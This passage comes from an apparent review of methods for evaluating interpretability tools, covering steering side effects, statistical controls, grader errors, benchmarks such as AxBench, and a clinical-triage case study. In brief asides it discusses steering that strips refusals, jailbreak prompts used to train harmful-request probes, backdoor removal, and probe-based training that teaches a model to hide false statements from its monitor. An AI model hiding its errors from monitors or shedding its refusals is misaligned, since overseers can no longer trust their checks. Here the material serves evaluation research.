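### Side effects on other safety behaviour

A model can keep its general abilities and still become less safe. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) applied five steering methods to three models, targeting refusal, hallucination or bias, and measured the effects across nine areas with 18 datasets. Their effectiveness score is the improvement divided by the largest improvement possible, so going from 80% to 90% scores 0.5. Their entanglement score is the root mean square of the changes on datasets outside the target. For example, changes of +10, −10 and 0 points give √(200/3), or about 8.2 points. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling out, but it also counts improvements as entanglement, so readers still need the individual changes.

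Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and needlessly prolonging a conversation, got worse by up to 76%. Someone who checked only reasoning would have called the steering harmless. Steering against hallucination also shifted political answers, by as much as 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. The refusal experiments removed refusals, as an attacker would want, so they are a poor guide to tools that developers would deploy. But social behaviours were among the most affected areas whichever behaviour the researchers targeted.

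Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, looked for side effects among 67 behaviours in three models. Steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33% to 50% of the pairs they tested, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, while random directions moved scores by about 0.007. Many of these changes are probably harmless. About 64% of the variation followed a single pattern, in which the model became more elaborate or more terse.

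Testers can't easily guess which behaviours steering will make worse. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Ong and colleagues found that the common shortcut of checking whether a steering direction resembles the model's refusal direction did not predict the effect on refusal. Their forecast from the unsteered model's activations did better, correctly predicting whether a flagged behaviour would increase or decrease in 68–78% of cases. That could help a developer decide what to test first, but it's too inaccurate to replace the test.

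### Setting a limit on the damage

Because steering can have many side effects, researchers tend to combine them into one number. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma models with 15 metrics. They averaged eleven side effects, including fluency, mathematics, bias and vulnerability to jailbreaks, and compared the average with how strongly the output expressed the target concept. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than their main prompting baseline without doing more damage on average.

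An average is convenient for ranking methods, but it can hide a serious failure when deciding whether to approve one. An average loss of 0.05 over eleven metrics could mean a loss of 0.05 on each, or no loss on ten and 0.55 on resistance to jailbreaks. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by setting separate gates for control of the target behaviour, general capability and robustness to prompt changes. It fixes the steering strength beforehand, and a high score at one gate can't make up for failure at another. This suits a safety claim better because a hospital, for example, wouldn't accept a model that is easier to jailbreak in return for better grammar.

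Orgad and colleagues set no numerical limit on such damage in their checklist. Raj tried three limits, allowing a loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three multiple-choice tests. For each of 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect within the limit, then kept it fixed while repeating the measurements on new questions.

| Allowed loss | Combinations with any acceptable steering | Passed on new questions |
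|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

To pass, steering had to keep its effect on the behaviour and stay within the limit on side effects. Even with a limit of 3 points, more than a quarter of the settings that had looked acceptable failed the second test, so developers shouldn't report side effects measured on the same data they used to choose the steering strength.

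A limit also protects only the abilities on its list. The settings chosen under the 3-point limit lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of math word problems that Raj had left off the list, by an average of 10.24 points. This seems to conflict with Siu and colleagues' finding that reasoning was robust, but they used multiple-choice questions, whereas GSM8K requires the model to write out several steps, any of which can go wrong. They also discarded settings that changed the model's output too much on ordinary prompts. The hospital should base its list on what its staff use the model for, which may include arithmetic and answers in other languages.

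### How sure the numbers are

The hospital ran both versions of its model on the same 60 hazards. The result was the same on 45 of them, so those give no evidence about which version is better. McNemar's test uses only the 15 that changed. If steering made no real difference, each of the 15 would be as likely to get worse as to get better, like a coin toss. The chance of at least 12 heads in 15 tosses is 1.8%, or 3.5% if an equally lopsided result the other way also counts.

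If the hospital had treated the two runs as separate groups of 60 patients, the corresponding figure would have been about 10%. Pairing makes the test more sensitive here because both versions receive the same easy and difficult messages. Pairing doesn't suit the coding company's trial, because the two groups of reviewers read different reports.

The same net gain of nine hazards would be much less convincing if steering had corrected 24 misses and lost 15 detections, because a split at least that uneven happens by chance about 20% of the time.

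McNemar's test checks whether there is an effect, but the hospital also needs to know how large it is. The 95% confidence interval for the 15-point gain runs from about 3 to 27 points, or about 2 to 16 extra hazards caught. Each extra hazard caught could then come with anywhere from 3 to 27 false alarms. Steering probably helps, but 60 hazards are too few to show whether the benefit justifies the false alarms.

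Replies can also change for reasons unrelated to steering. If the software samples tokens at random, an unsteered model that has a 50% chance of catching each hazard will, on a second run, catch about half the hazards it missed the first time and miss about half the ones it caught. Researchers can avoid this by always taking the most probable token, or measure it by running the unsteered model twice.

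Many results also come from fewer independent cases than they seem to. Sprejer and colleagues collected 2,394 replies for each method on each model, but to only 171 questions, and a hard question is likely to be hard under all 14 requests. One remedy is a bootstrap, which draws thousands of new samples from the results and measures how much the average varies between them. When Raj combined free-text scores from several models, the bootstrap drew all the results for a prompt together, so that the prompt didn't count as several independent cases.

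Testing for many side effects creates the opposite danger of finding some that aren't there. Ong and colleagues tested about 3,400 pairs of behaviours in one model. At the usual 5% level, chance would make about 170 of them look significant. They applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false discoveries to about 5% of the reported effects.

### Small counts and zeros

Rates calculated from few cases need confidence intervals that work for small samples. For the 3 lost detections out of 30, the simplest textbook formula gives a disruption rate interval of −1% to 21%, which includes impossible negative values. The Wilson interval, which Basu and colleagues use, is 3.5% to 25.6%. The 40% correction rate has an interval of about 25% to 58%.

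The Wilson interval also works when the observed count is zero. In the study by Basu and colleagues, steering with SAE features corrected none of 79 missed hazards, which gives an interval from 0 to 4.6%. If the true correction rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no corrections in 79 attempts would be 0.9^79, or about 1 in 4,000. If it were 1%, the chance would be 45%. So a correction rate above 5% is very unlikely for similar cases with the same features and steering strengths, but the result can't distinguish a method that never works from one that corrects 1% of misses.

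The same caution applies when researchers fail to find side effects. On GSM8K, the average loss was over 10 points, yet 42 of Raj's 56 combinations had an interval that included zero, so most showed no clear loss individually. Raj used only 64 questions, too few to reliably detect a drop of that size in a single combination.

For the three tests on the protected list, Raj reversed the burden of proof, so a setting passed only if the lower end of its confidence interval stayed within the limit. This guards against missing a loss but can reject harmless steering. Suppose steering corrects 50 answers out of 1,500 and makes 50 others wrong. Accuracy stays the same, but the lower end of a 95% interval is about −1.3 points, so the setting fails a 1-point limit. A developer who wants to promise a very small loss therefore needs a test with many more questions. Raj acknowledges that the low pass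 rate at 1 point may partly reflect statistical uncertainty rather than real damage.

### When the grader is wrong

All these figures depend on each reply being graded correctly. When there are thousands of replies, researchers usually have a program or another language model grade them. Basu and colleagues used a keyword list, and refining the list raised the unsteered model's measured sensitivity from 45% to 73%.

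Suppose the hospital's grader recognises 80% of the replies that flag a hazard and wrongly credits 5% of those that don't. The grader will then measure a true sensitivity of 50% as 42.5% (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5%) and a true sensitivity of 65% as 53.75%, so a gain of 15 points will appear as 11.25. If the hospital knows both rates, it can recover the true sensitivity by subtracting 5 points from the measured sensitivity and dividing by 0.75 (80% − 5%).

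Grading errors also change the number of false alarms. Before steering, the model replied to 846 harmless messages without a warning. A grader that misreads 5% of those replies as warnings adds about 42 false alarms, nearly as many as steering did.

Basu and colleagues argue that their keyword list was equally error-prone on steered and unsteered replies and so didn't bias the estimated effects. But equal errors still reduce the measured gain, as in the hospital's case, and the errors may not be equal. Steering can change how a model words its warnings. If the steered replies use the word "emergency" more often, the grader might recognise 95% of real warnings instead of 80%. Measured sensitivity would then rise from 42.5% to 50% even though the model caught no more hazards.

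Some researchers check their graders. Bhalla and colleagues had people rate 100 outputs from each model without telling them how the outputs were produced, and the correlation with the language model's coherence ratings ranged from 0.71 to 0.94. Ong and colleagues used a second language model, whose scores had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first model's. High correlations are some evidence that a grader is reliable, but they don't rule out a consistent bias, since a grader that scored every reply one point too high would correlate perfectly with an accurate one. Two language models may also make the same mistakes. The hospital would learn more by asking clinicians to grade a random sample of steered and unsteered replies, without telling them which is which, and calculating the automatic grader's two error rates separately for each group.

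## Controls and comparisons with simpler methods

In the hospital's trial, steering corrected 12 of the 30 misses and lost 3 of the 30 detections. Even if every reply was graded correctly, those counts don't show that the steering direction had anything to do with danger. The replies might have changed because the software sampled them again, or because steering of that strength in any direction would have changed them. A control run leaves out the tool's specific content and keeps everything else the same, to show how much of the effect would have appeared anyway.

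### Running the model again

The simplest control is a second run of the unsteered model, which shows how many replies change through random sampling alone.

Suppose the model catches every hazard with the same probability *s*, its original sensitivity, and an intervention merely causes the answer to be drawn again, independently of the first run. On average, the second run catches a share *s* of the hazards that the first run missed (the correction rate) and misses a share 1 − *s* of those the first run caught (the disruption rate).

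Testing a tool only on a model's known failures makes a useless tool look best on a good model. At a sensitivity of 80%, the model catches 48 of 60 hazards and misses 12. A tool that does no more than draw the answers again corrects 80% of the misses and loses 20% of the detections. Both come to 9.6 hazards on average, so sensitivity stays the same. But someone who tried the tool only on the 12 misses would see most of them corrected and none of the losses.

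In practice some hazards are harder than others, so fewer replies change than if all were equally hard. If the probability of catching a hazard varies between hazards with variance *v*, the expected correction rate is *s* − *v*/(1 − *s*), and the expected disruption rate is (1 − *s*) − *v*/*s*. For example, if the model catches half the hazards 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, *s* is 0.5, *v* is 0.16, and both rates are 18%. On the hospital's 60 hazards, that means about five corrections and five disruptions, compared with 15 of each if the hazards were equally hard. The hospital can't know *v* in advance, so it should run the unsteered model several times and count how many replies change between runs.

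Resampling the answers produces as many corrections as losses on average, however much the difficulty varies. Unlike a correction rate alone, McNemar's test guards against the mistake because it compares these two numbers.

This control shows no changes if the software always picks the most probable token. Steering could still have the same effect as a redraw, because a push in any direction may change replies that were close to the borderline. To detect that, the hospital needs to test a push in a different direction.

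### Random directions and random features

The hospital can generate a list of random numbers, scale it to the same magnitude as the steering direction, and add it at the same layer. If this also corrects about 12 misses and loses about 3 detections, the hospital has no evidence that its own direction represents danger. The result from one random direction could be a fluke, so it's better to try 20. Even then, a steering direction no better than the random ones would come first out of 21 about 5% of the time.

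Outperforming random directions is a fairly weak test. In a layer with 3,584 activations per token, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction that later layers use, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.017 (1/√3584). It may therefore have very little effect, as in the study by Ong and colleagues, where random directions hardly changed the scores. A direction that only makes replies longer could easily outperform it.

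The hospital can make the control stricter by shuffling the labels on its training messages and computing a direction from them the same way. It can also steer towards a real but irrelevant concept, such as cooking. If steering towards cooking also makes the model flag more emergencies, the original direction may have worked by disturbing the model in some general way.

Randomly chosen SAE features can serve as a control for feature steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, drew 100 features at random from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of labelled features, and steered with each one towards the concept its label named. They then did the same with features that their own procedure had selected, keeping Neuronpedia's labels, and these steered better. Since the labels came from the same source in both cases, part of the procedure's benefit came from choosing better features.

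Researchers can randomise the model as well. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026) trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, an automatic pipeline scored these features about as interpretable as features from trained models. A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model has learned.

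In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic data with known features, and SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Real activations may differ from synthetic ones, and a single recovered feature could still be useful. But both results mean that the hospital can't treat a feature's label as evidence of what steering with it will do.

### Checking that the intervention did something

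If steering had corrected no misses, the hospital might have concluded that its model doesn't use the information. But a programming error could produce the same result, for example by editing the wrong layer or setting a feature to the value it already had. To rule this out, the hospital should record the activations after the edited layer and the final logits, with and without steering. If they are identical, steering didn't change the computation. If the logits changed but no reply did, steering took effect but was too weak. For example, the answer is still YES if the output margin falls from 3.0 to 2.2.

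An intervention can also change more than the tester intended. An SAE reproduces activations imperfectly, so passing them through it alters them even if nobody edits a feature. For example, an SAE might turn two neurons' activations from (3, 4) into (3, 3). The original vector has length 5 and the error has length 1, so the activations change by 20% before any edit. Bhalla and colleagues found this error significant in practice. A tester can measure its effect by running the model with the SAE in place and no features edited. Jørgensen and Hansen removed the problem by calculating the error and adding it back after the edit.

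A null result also needs a positive control, an intervention that should certainly work in the same set-up. The hospital could add a line to each message reporting that the patient has collapsed and isn't breathing. If the measured number of warnings doesn't rise sharply, either the model isn't receiving the text or the grader isn't recognising warnings, and in both cases the null result for steering is uninformative. Jørgensen and Hansen found such a grading problem when they read their steered texts. The language model used as a grader had given a score of zero to some texts that clearly matched the intended topic.

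### Several strengths, and separate data

Testing a steering tool at only one strength can hide its benefits or its harms. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried 14 strengths in *AxBench*, a benchmark for steering and detection. As the strength increased, replies followed the user's instruction less well. At the earlier layers, replies expressed the target concept more strongly up to a point and then less strongly, while at the later layers, expression mostly kept rising.

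The same numerical strength can also change activations by very different amounts in two methods, so a ranking at one setting would depend partly on how each method scales its numbers. Bhalla and colleagues therefore compared methods by the size of the change relative to the original activations. SAEs, probes and steering vectors needed much larger changes than the logit lens to steer the model reasonably often.

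Trying many strengths creates a new risk that the best result is due to luck. Suppose the hospital tries 20 strengths, none of which has any effect, and chance typically shifts each measured gain by 5 points. If the 20 results were independent, the best would show a gain of about 9 points on average, which would vanish on new messages.

The hospital should therefore fit the direction on one set of messages, choose the strength on a second and report results from a third. All of a patient's messages should go into the same set, or the direction may succeed by picking up the patient's writing style. Wu and colleagues used ten instructions for each concept, five to choose the strength and five to test it.

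Jørgensen and Hansen had 20 replies at each strength, so they repeatedly split the replies in two, choosing the strength on one part and scoring it on the other. They also held out one of their two layers, and four of the eleven online forums that supplied their topics, while developing the method. This matters because researchers who keep adjusting a method until it works can fit it to their test cases without training on them.

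### Choosing the alternatives

The controls can show that the steering direction matters. To decide whether to use steering, the hospital also has to know what else it could do with the same messages. It has already labelled some of them to find the direction, and it could use those labels in at least four other ways:

- Prompting: write an instruction about emergencies and improve it by checking the results on the labelled messages.
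- Few-shot examples: put several labelled messages in the prompt, so that the model can imitate them.
- Fine-tuning: train the model further on the labelled messages. A cheap version called LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone.
- A text classifier: train a separate program that sees only the words of a message.

Each method should get the same labelled data and similar effort. If the hospital tries 20 steering strengths but only one hastily written prompt, the result partly reflects the difference in effort. It could instead try 20 prompts and choose the best one using the same messages it uses to choose the strength. A probe can also be compared with the output margin, which needs no training.

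Results depend heavily on the quality of the simpler method. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes on SAE features from the last token of each text and compared them with ordinary methods that used the original activations. The SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. They won on 19.6% when they could use features from every token but the ordinary methods were still limited to the last one. That share fell to 8.7% once the researchers gave the ordinary methods a good way to combine all the tokens, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from a weak comparison.

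### AxBench

Among these studies, AxBench is the largest direct comparison of steering against prompting and fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from the labels of existing SAE features and tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model at two layers each. A language model wrote examples that expressed each concept, and the researchers collected others that didn't. Each method that needed training could use 144 examples per concept.

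In the detection test, a method had to tell texts that expressed the concept from texts that didn't. Some texts without the concept used a related word in another sense, so that matching keywords wouldn't be enough. In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while the method pushed it towards the concept. A language model then scored each reply 0, 1 or 2 on each of three qualities, which were expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency.

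The overall steering score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, or 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1), or 1.5. A zero on any of them makes the overall score zero, so gibberish scores zero even if it mentions the concept often.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a form of fine-tuning that learns changes to activations | – | 0.741 |
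| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting steered best, and SAE features scored less than a fifth as high. Researchers could choose among 14 strengths for the steering methods but had no such setting for prompting, so extra tuning doesn't explain prompting's lead. That lead was also larger on the larger model, where prompting scored about 1.07 and LoReFT about 0.77. On the smaller model, the two scored almost the same. Hospitals and companies mostly use models far larger than either, so the gap may be wider on those models, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

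In detection, by contrast, three methods that read activations scored slightly higher than prompting, which here meant asking a separate language model to rate the text. A method that only counts words came within 0.03 of the best score without access to any model's internals. Wu and colleagues point out that word counts benefit from statistical quirks in text written by a language model, so they may do worse on real messages. Still, a company that reports an AUROC of 0.94 for a probe without also testing a text classifier hasn't shown that the activations were necessary.

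The table also shows that good detection doesn't imply good steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors and one of the worst ways to steer. Choosing SAE features with labelled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made their steering slightly worse. Bhalla and colleagues also found probes that reached 100% accuracy on test data but steered poorly. They suspect the probes had learned things that merely accompanied the topic in the training sentences. Such a probe still detects the topic as long as those things accompany it, but pushing the model along the probe's direction changes the wrong things.

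### A partial rebuttal

Wu and colleagues attribute at least part of the SAEs' poor results to bad labels. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this by relabelling features using the tags that users give their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. A feature active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" received that label. They kept the 50 best matches and ran the AxBench steering test on the larger Gemma model.

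With the new labels, features from several forums steered about as well as LoRA had in the original study. Random features with their old labels did about as badly as Wu and colleagues had reported, so the improvement doesn't come from a more lenient test. The relabeled features expressed the concept nearly as well as prompting did but still scored lower overall, so most of the remaining gap lies in fluency and following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" that makes a model less useful in production.

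The comparison with LoRA somewhat favours the features, because LoRA was scored on the original AxBench concepts, while the features were tested on new, simpler concepts, and only on those that matched best. Prompting scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, so LoRA might have too. The rebuttal establishes that AxBench underestimated what well-labelled features can do, but it doesn't overturn the ranking of prompting above steering, which Yang and colleagues also found in 2026 with a different set of methods.

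### Sparse autoencoders as detectors

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had worked extensively on SAEs and wanted to know whether they helped with a task that people outside the field care about. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test of SAEs for detecting harmful user requests. They hypothesized that a probe built on a few meaningful features would ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so work better on new kinds of request.

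The probes were trained on about 4,000 prompts. Some included jailbreaks, which are additions meant to trick a model into complying. Others contained harmful text within a harmless request, such as a question about how many words the text had. The 3,850 prompts in the main test came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and harmless requests that were absent from the training data.

An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features handled prompts like those in training but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Retraining the SAEs on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than the ordinary probe, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

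The linear probe was a positive control. It succeeded on the same activations, so the SAEs can't have failed because the task was impossible or the information was missing. The result also shows a white-box tool working. Smith and colleagues expect that developers could already use linear probes for monitoring that takes little compute.

The SAEs did help in one way, by revealing accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as endings in brackets, which the researchers then removed. Removing them may have helped the linear probe, which could otherwise have learned the formatting. Smith and colleagues think they would plausibly have found the problem without SAEs, given more time.

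Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader test with 113 yes-or-no datasets, on topics from grammar to front-page headlines. For each dataset, they tried five ordinary methods, picked the best on validation data and used it on the test data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes added to the options, reasoning that useful SAEs should improve the final result. With plenty of training data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 datasets, but average performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also brought no meaningful improvement when the researchers limited the training data or made one answer rare. When some training labels were wrong, they compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression, a standard linear method, and again found no meaningful improvement.

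One dataset shows why SAE features may not carry over to new conditions. A feature for mentions of a living room had an AUROC of 0.99 in English. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase. Someone who trusted the feature's label would have expected it to recognise living rooms in any language.

The same study has a result more favourable to SAEs. In one grammar dataset, a vote by three language models disagreed with a quarter of the original labels on 1,000 sentences. Where the original label was apparently wrong, a single SAE feature did much better than an ordinary probe. But the two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the feature must have done worse where the original label was right. The feature could help find labelling errors, but the probe was able to find them too.

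### Was it a fair test?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to Smith and colleagues' conclusions. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into meaningful concepts might not produce better probes, because a classifier that depends on only a few concepts won't necessarily work better. He also doesn't count a linear probe as interpretability if people use it only as a classifier and learn nothing from its direction. On that view, the experiment shows that interpretability wasn't needed for this task, and provides little evidence about SAEs in particular.

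Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable when nobody has data that isolates the unwanted behaviour. In one of his experiments, a classifier predicted people's occupations from short biographies but relied on their gender. His team removed the SAE features that people recognised as being about gender. This required no examples labelled by gender, which an ordinary probe or fine-tuning run would have needed.

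Even there, the simpler method of deleting gendered words from the text worked well. Marks accepts that this makes the result less impressive, but maintains that harder cases exist, such as distinguishing a model that reports what it believes from one that reports what it thinks the user believes. Another commenter doubts that such cases would arise often, since a developer could put the effort that interpretability requires into collecting better data instead.

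A trial could settle this for a particular problem. One team would have a week to remove the unwanted behaviour using an SAE, and another would have a week to remove it by writing new training data or filtering the old. Neither team would start with labelled examples of the behaviour, and both would face the same final test. If the second team did as well, the missing labels would have been only an inconvenience for the simpler methods.

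### Internal signals in training

Steering and monitoring happen while a model is in use, but developers can also use internal signals to train it, and Orgad and colleagues describe several examples. Influence functions estimate how much each training example affects a model's behaviour. In 2025 Agia and others used them to find harmful demonstrations in robot training, and achieved state-of-the-art results with a third of the original data. The natural control would be to train on a random third of the data, because the original set might have contained more data than the robot needed. In latent adversarial training, developers disturb a model's activations during training so that it learns to behave well despite the disturbance. Orgad and colleagues credit this method with removing backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour.

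According to Orgad and colleagues, findings from interpretability inspired representation fine-tuning, the family of methods that includes LoReFT. AxBench compared LoReFT directly with LoRA, and LoReFT scored higher (0.741 to 0.615), so those findings may have led to a better training method. But a developer can use LoReFT without interpreting anything, and AxBench didn't measure side effects such as lost knowledge or weaker refusals.

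A more direct approach is to use a probe's output as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a developer has the model write many answers and trains it to produce more of the kind that score well. If a probe can detect false statements from the model's activations, the developer can reward answers that the probe classifies as true. Goodfire claims to have halved one model's hallucinations with training informed by interpretability, and such a claim needs several checks.

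A model can make fewer false statements by answering fewer questions. Suppose that, out of 1,000 questions, a model originally answers 700 correctly, makes a false statement on 200 and declines 100. After training, it answers 500 correctly, makes a false statement on 100 and declines 400. The number of false statements has halved, but users get 200 fewer correct answers, and the share of answers that are false has fallen only from 22% to 17%.

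The developer must also measure how often the model's answers are false without using the probe, because training rewards any change that improves the probe's score, including changes that hide false statements from it. Suppose the probe flags 20% of answers before training and 5% after, while fact-checkers find that 20% were false before and 15% after. Most of the apparent improvement then comes from the model's activations no longer matching what the probe learned, which also makes the probe a worse monitor than it was before training.

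The controls used for steering also apply here. One copy of the model should receive the same amount of training with the probe's scores shuffled among the answers, to show the effect of the extra training alone. Another should be rewarded by a language model that is given only the answers. If that copy improves as much as the one trained on the probe's real scores, the probe's access to activations has added nothing except perhaps a lower cost.

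Developers can also steer during training. Persona vectors are directions for character traits, such as flattery. A developer who has to fine-tune a model on data that might encourage flattery can add the flattery direction during training, so that training shifts the weights less toward the trait, and remove the direction afterwards. Two simpler methods to compare this with are filtering the data and asking for flattery in the prompt during training, then dropping the request later. Adding a random direction of the same size instead would show whether the effect depends on the flattery direction itself. Because training changes the weights permanently, the developer has to check the finished model for side effects with steering off.

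### Cost, speed and reach

A less accurate tool can still be worth using if it needs much less computation. A linear probe on a layer with 3,584 activations needs 3,584 multiplications per token, while a second language model with seven billion weights needs roughly seven billion, about two million times as many. A company that can't afford to run a second model on every token might still be able to run a probe on every token.

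To test this argument, the company should compare methods at the same cost. Suppose its coding agent writes 100,000 reports, of which 1,000 are false, and the company can pay for a second model to read 5,000 of them. The second model recognises 80% of the false reports it reads.

| How the company picks 5,000 reports | False reports among them | False reports caught |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50 | 40 |
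| Highest scores from a text classifier | 500 | 400 |
| Highest scores from a probe | 700 | 560 |

In this hypothetical example, the probe catches 520 more false reports than random selection does, but only 160 more than a text classifier that may take just as little compute. The case for the probe should be based on its advantage over the classifier.

The cost of building a tool also matters. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each generated example, so 144 examples for a new concept cost less than a cent. Training an SAE is expensive, but it yields thousands of features, including some that nobody thought to look for. An SAE therefore makes more sense for a developer who needs many concepts or doesn't know which ones matter. A hospital with one well-defined task gets little for the expense, unless somebody has already published an SAE for its model.

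Steering a model takes almost no extra computation, an advantage over methods that run the model more than once. The hospital could, for example, run its unsteered model twice and flag a message if either reply contains a warning. If all hazards are equally hard, that would catch 75% of them (1 − 0.5²), with false alarms on 19% of harmless messages (1 − 0.9²). Steering caught 65%, with false alarms on 15%. Which is better depends on how the hospital weighs missed hazards against false alarms and whether it has the computing capacity to run the model twice per message.

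Prompting may not work in some cases. Bhalla and colleagues couldn't use it on GPT-2 because the model hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Users can also persuade a model to ignore its instructions, but they can't directly switch off a change to its activations. An attacker may still find wording that cancels the effect of steering, so to learn which method resists attacks better, the hospital would have to run the same attacks on the prompted and steered versions and let the attackers adapt to each.

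Kantamneni and colleagues mention a more specific success. In a 2024 study, Karvonen and others tried to stop a model from using regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, in the code it wrote. With few labelled examples available, switching off SAE features worked better than the alternatives. Smith and colleagues consider such settings somewhat niche or contrived, since a regular expression is a simple concept that an SAE can easily capture.

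A company that claims this kind of advantage should describe the difficult cases before testing and collect new examples of them. It should then find someone who wants prompting to win and give them a fair amount of time to make it work. If that person fails and the tool succeeds, the company has good evidence that the tool solves cases that prompting can't. If the company instead defines the difficult cases after testing, as those on which prompting happened to fail, it repeats the mistake of testing only on known failures. Even a second run of the same prompt would appear to solve some of those cases.

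## A worked case: correcting missed emergencies in clinical triage

In a paper published in March 2026, Basu and colleagues tested whether interpretability tools can correct a language model's dangerous mistakes. They tried four methods on medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. A probe could identify the dangerous cases almost perfectly from the model's activations, but they concluded that the four methods "at best correct a minority of errors". The paper reports enough counts and settings for readers to check how far the data support that conclusion.

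The test used 400 patient messages. A physician wrote 200 of them. Of those, 132 described hazards, such as anaphylaxis or a drug interaction, and 68 were harmless. The other 200 were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes, and only 12 described hazards. Three physicians independently labelled every message and resolved disagreements by consensus.

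The two models were Steerling-8B (the concept bottleneck model) and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. The prompt described the message as shared by a care coordinator and asked whether it contained a hazard and what to do about it. A program then counted the reply as a detection if it contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

Without steering, Steerling detected 51 of the 144 hazards (35%) and raised false alarms on 78 of the 256 harmless messages. Qwen detected 65 hazards (45%) and raised 40 false alarms. The best probe on Qwen's activations, at layer 23, had an AUROC of 0.982.

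### The four methods

For each message, Basu and colleagues picked the 20 Steerling concepts whose activations differed most between detected and missed hazards, leaving that message out of the comparison. They then overwrote those concepts with fixed values. Of the five values they tried, zero worked best. This is odd, because switching off concepts associated with hazards should, if anything, make a model less likely to detect them.

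On Qwen, the researchers trained an SAE at layer 14 and set the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average level in detected hazards, or to twice that level. For the third method, they used the logit lens to pick layer 22 and added a direction there equal to the average activation for detected hazards minus the average for missed ones. The paper calls this activation patching, but it is steering, because it doesn't copy activations from another run. The fourth method uses the same formula at layer 23, where the probe was most accurate. The third and fourth methods are therefore almost identical, and at strength 5 they gained 11 and 10 detections, respectively.

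The paper reports corrections and losses but not the sensitivity after each intervention, which can be calculated from the counts. The Steerling rows cover only the 132 hazards the physician wrote.

| Intervention | Misses corrected | Detections lost | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steerling**, no steering | – | – | 35.6% |
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 29.5% |
| Hazard concepts set to high values from detected cases | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 | 31.8% |
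| Control: random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | 33.3% |
| **Qwen**, no steering | – | – | 45.1% |
| SAE hazard features, either level | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 45.1% |
| Control: random SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 45.1% |
| Direction at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | 45.1% |
| Direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 52.8% |
| Direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 45.1% |
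| Direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | 55.6% |
| Control: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 45.1% |
| Control: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | 41.0% |

The best result is a gain of 10.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 17. If steering made no difference, a split as uneven as 19 to 4 would happen about 0.3% of the time. The concept steering result looks alarming when the paper describes it as disrupting 53% of correct detections, but chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 17 to 25 about 28% of the time. The data don't show that concept steering lowered sensitivity at all. (These calculations, and the ones below, use the published figures but don't appear in the paper.)

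### Misses that weren't misses

Qwen often recommended urgent action in the third person, with wording like "contact the patient's healthcare provider". That is sensible advice for a care coordinator, but it contains none of the phrases the program looked for, so the program counted the reply as a miss. The published phrase list even omits "contact doctor", which the prompt gave as an example of an action. When Basu and colleagues regraded the unsteered replies with a refined list, Qwen's count of detected hazards rose from 65 to 105, and its sensitivity from 45.1% to 72.9%. In at least 40 of its 79 original misses, then, Qwen had detected the hazard but used different words.

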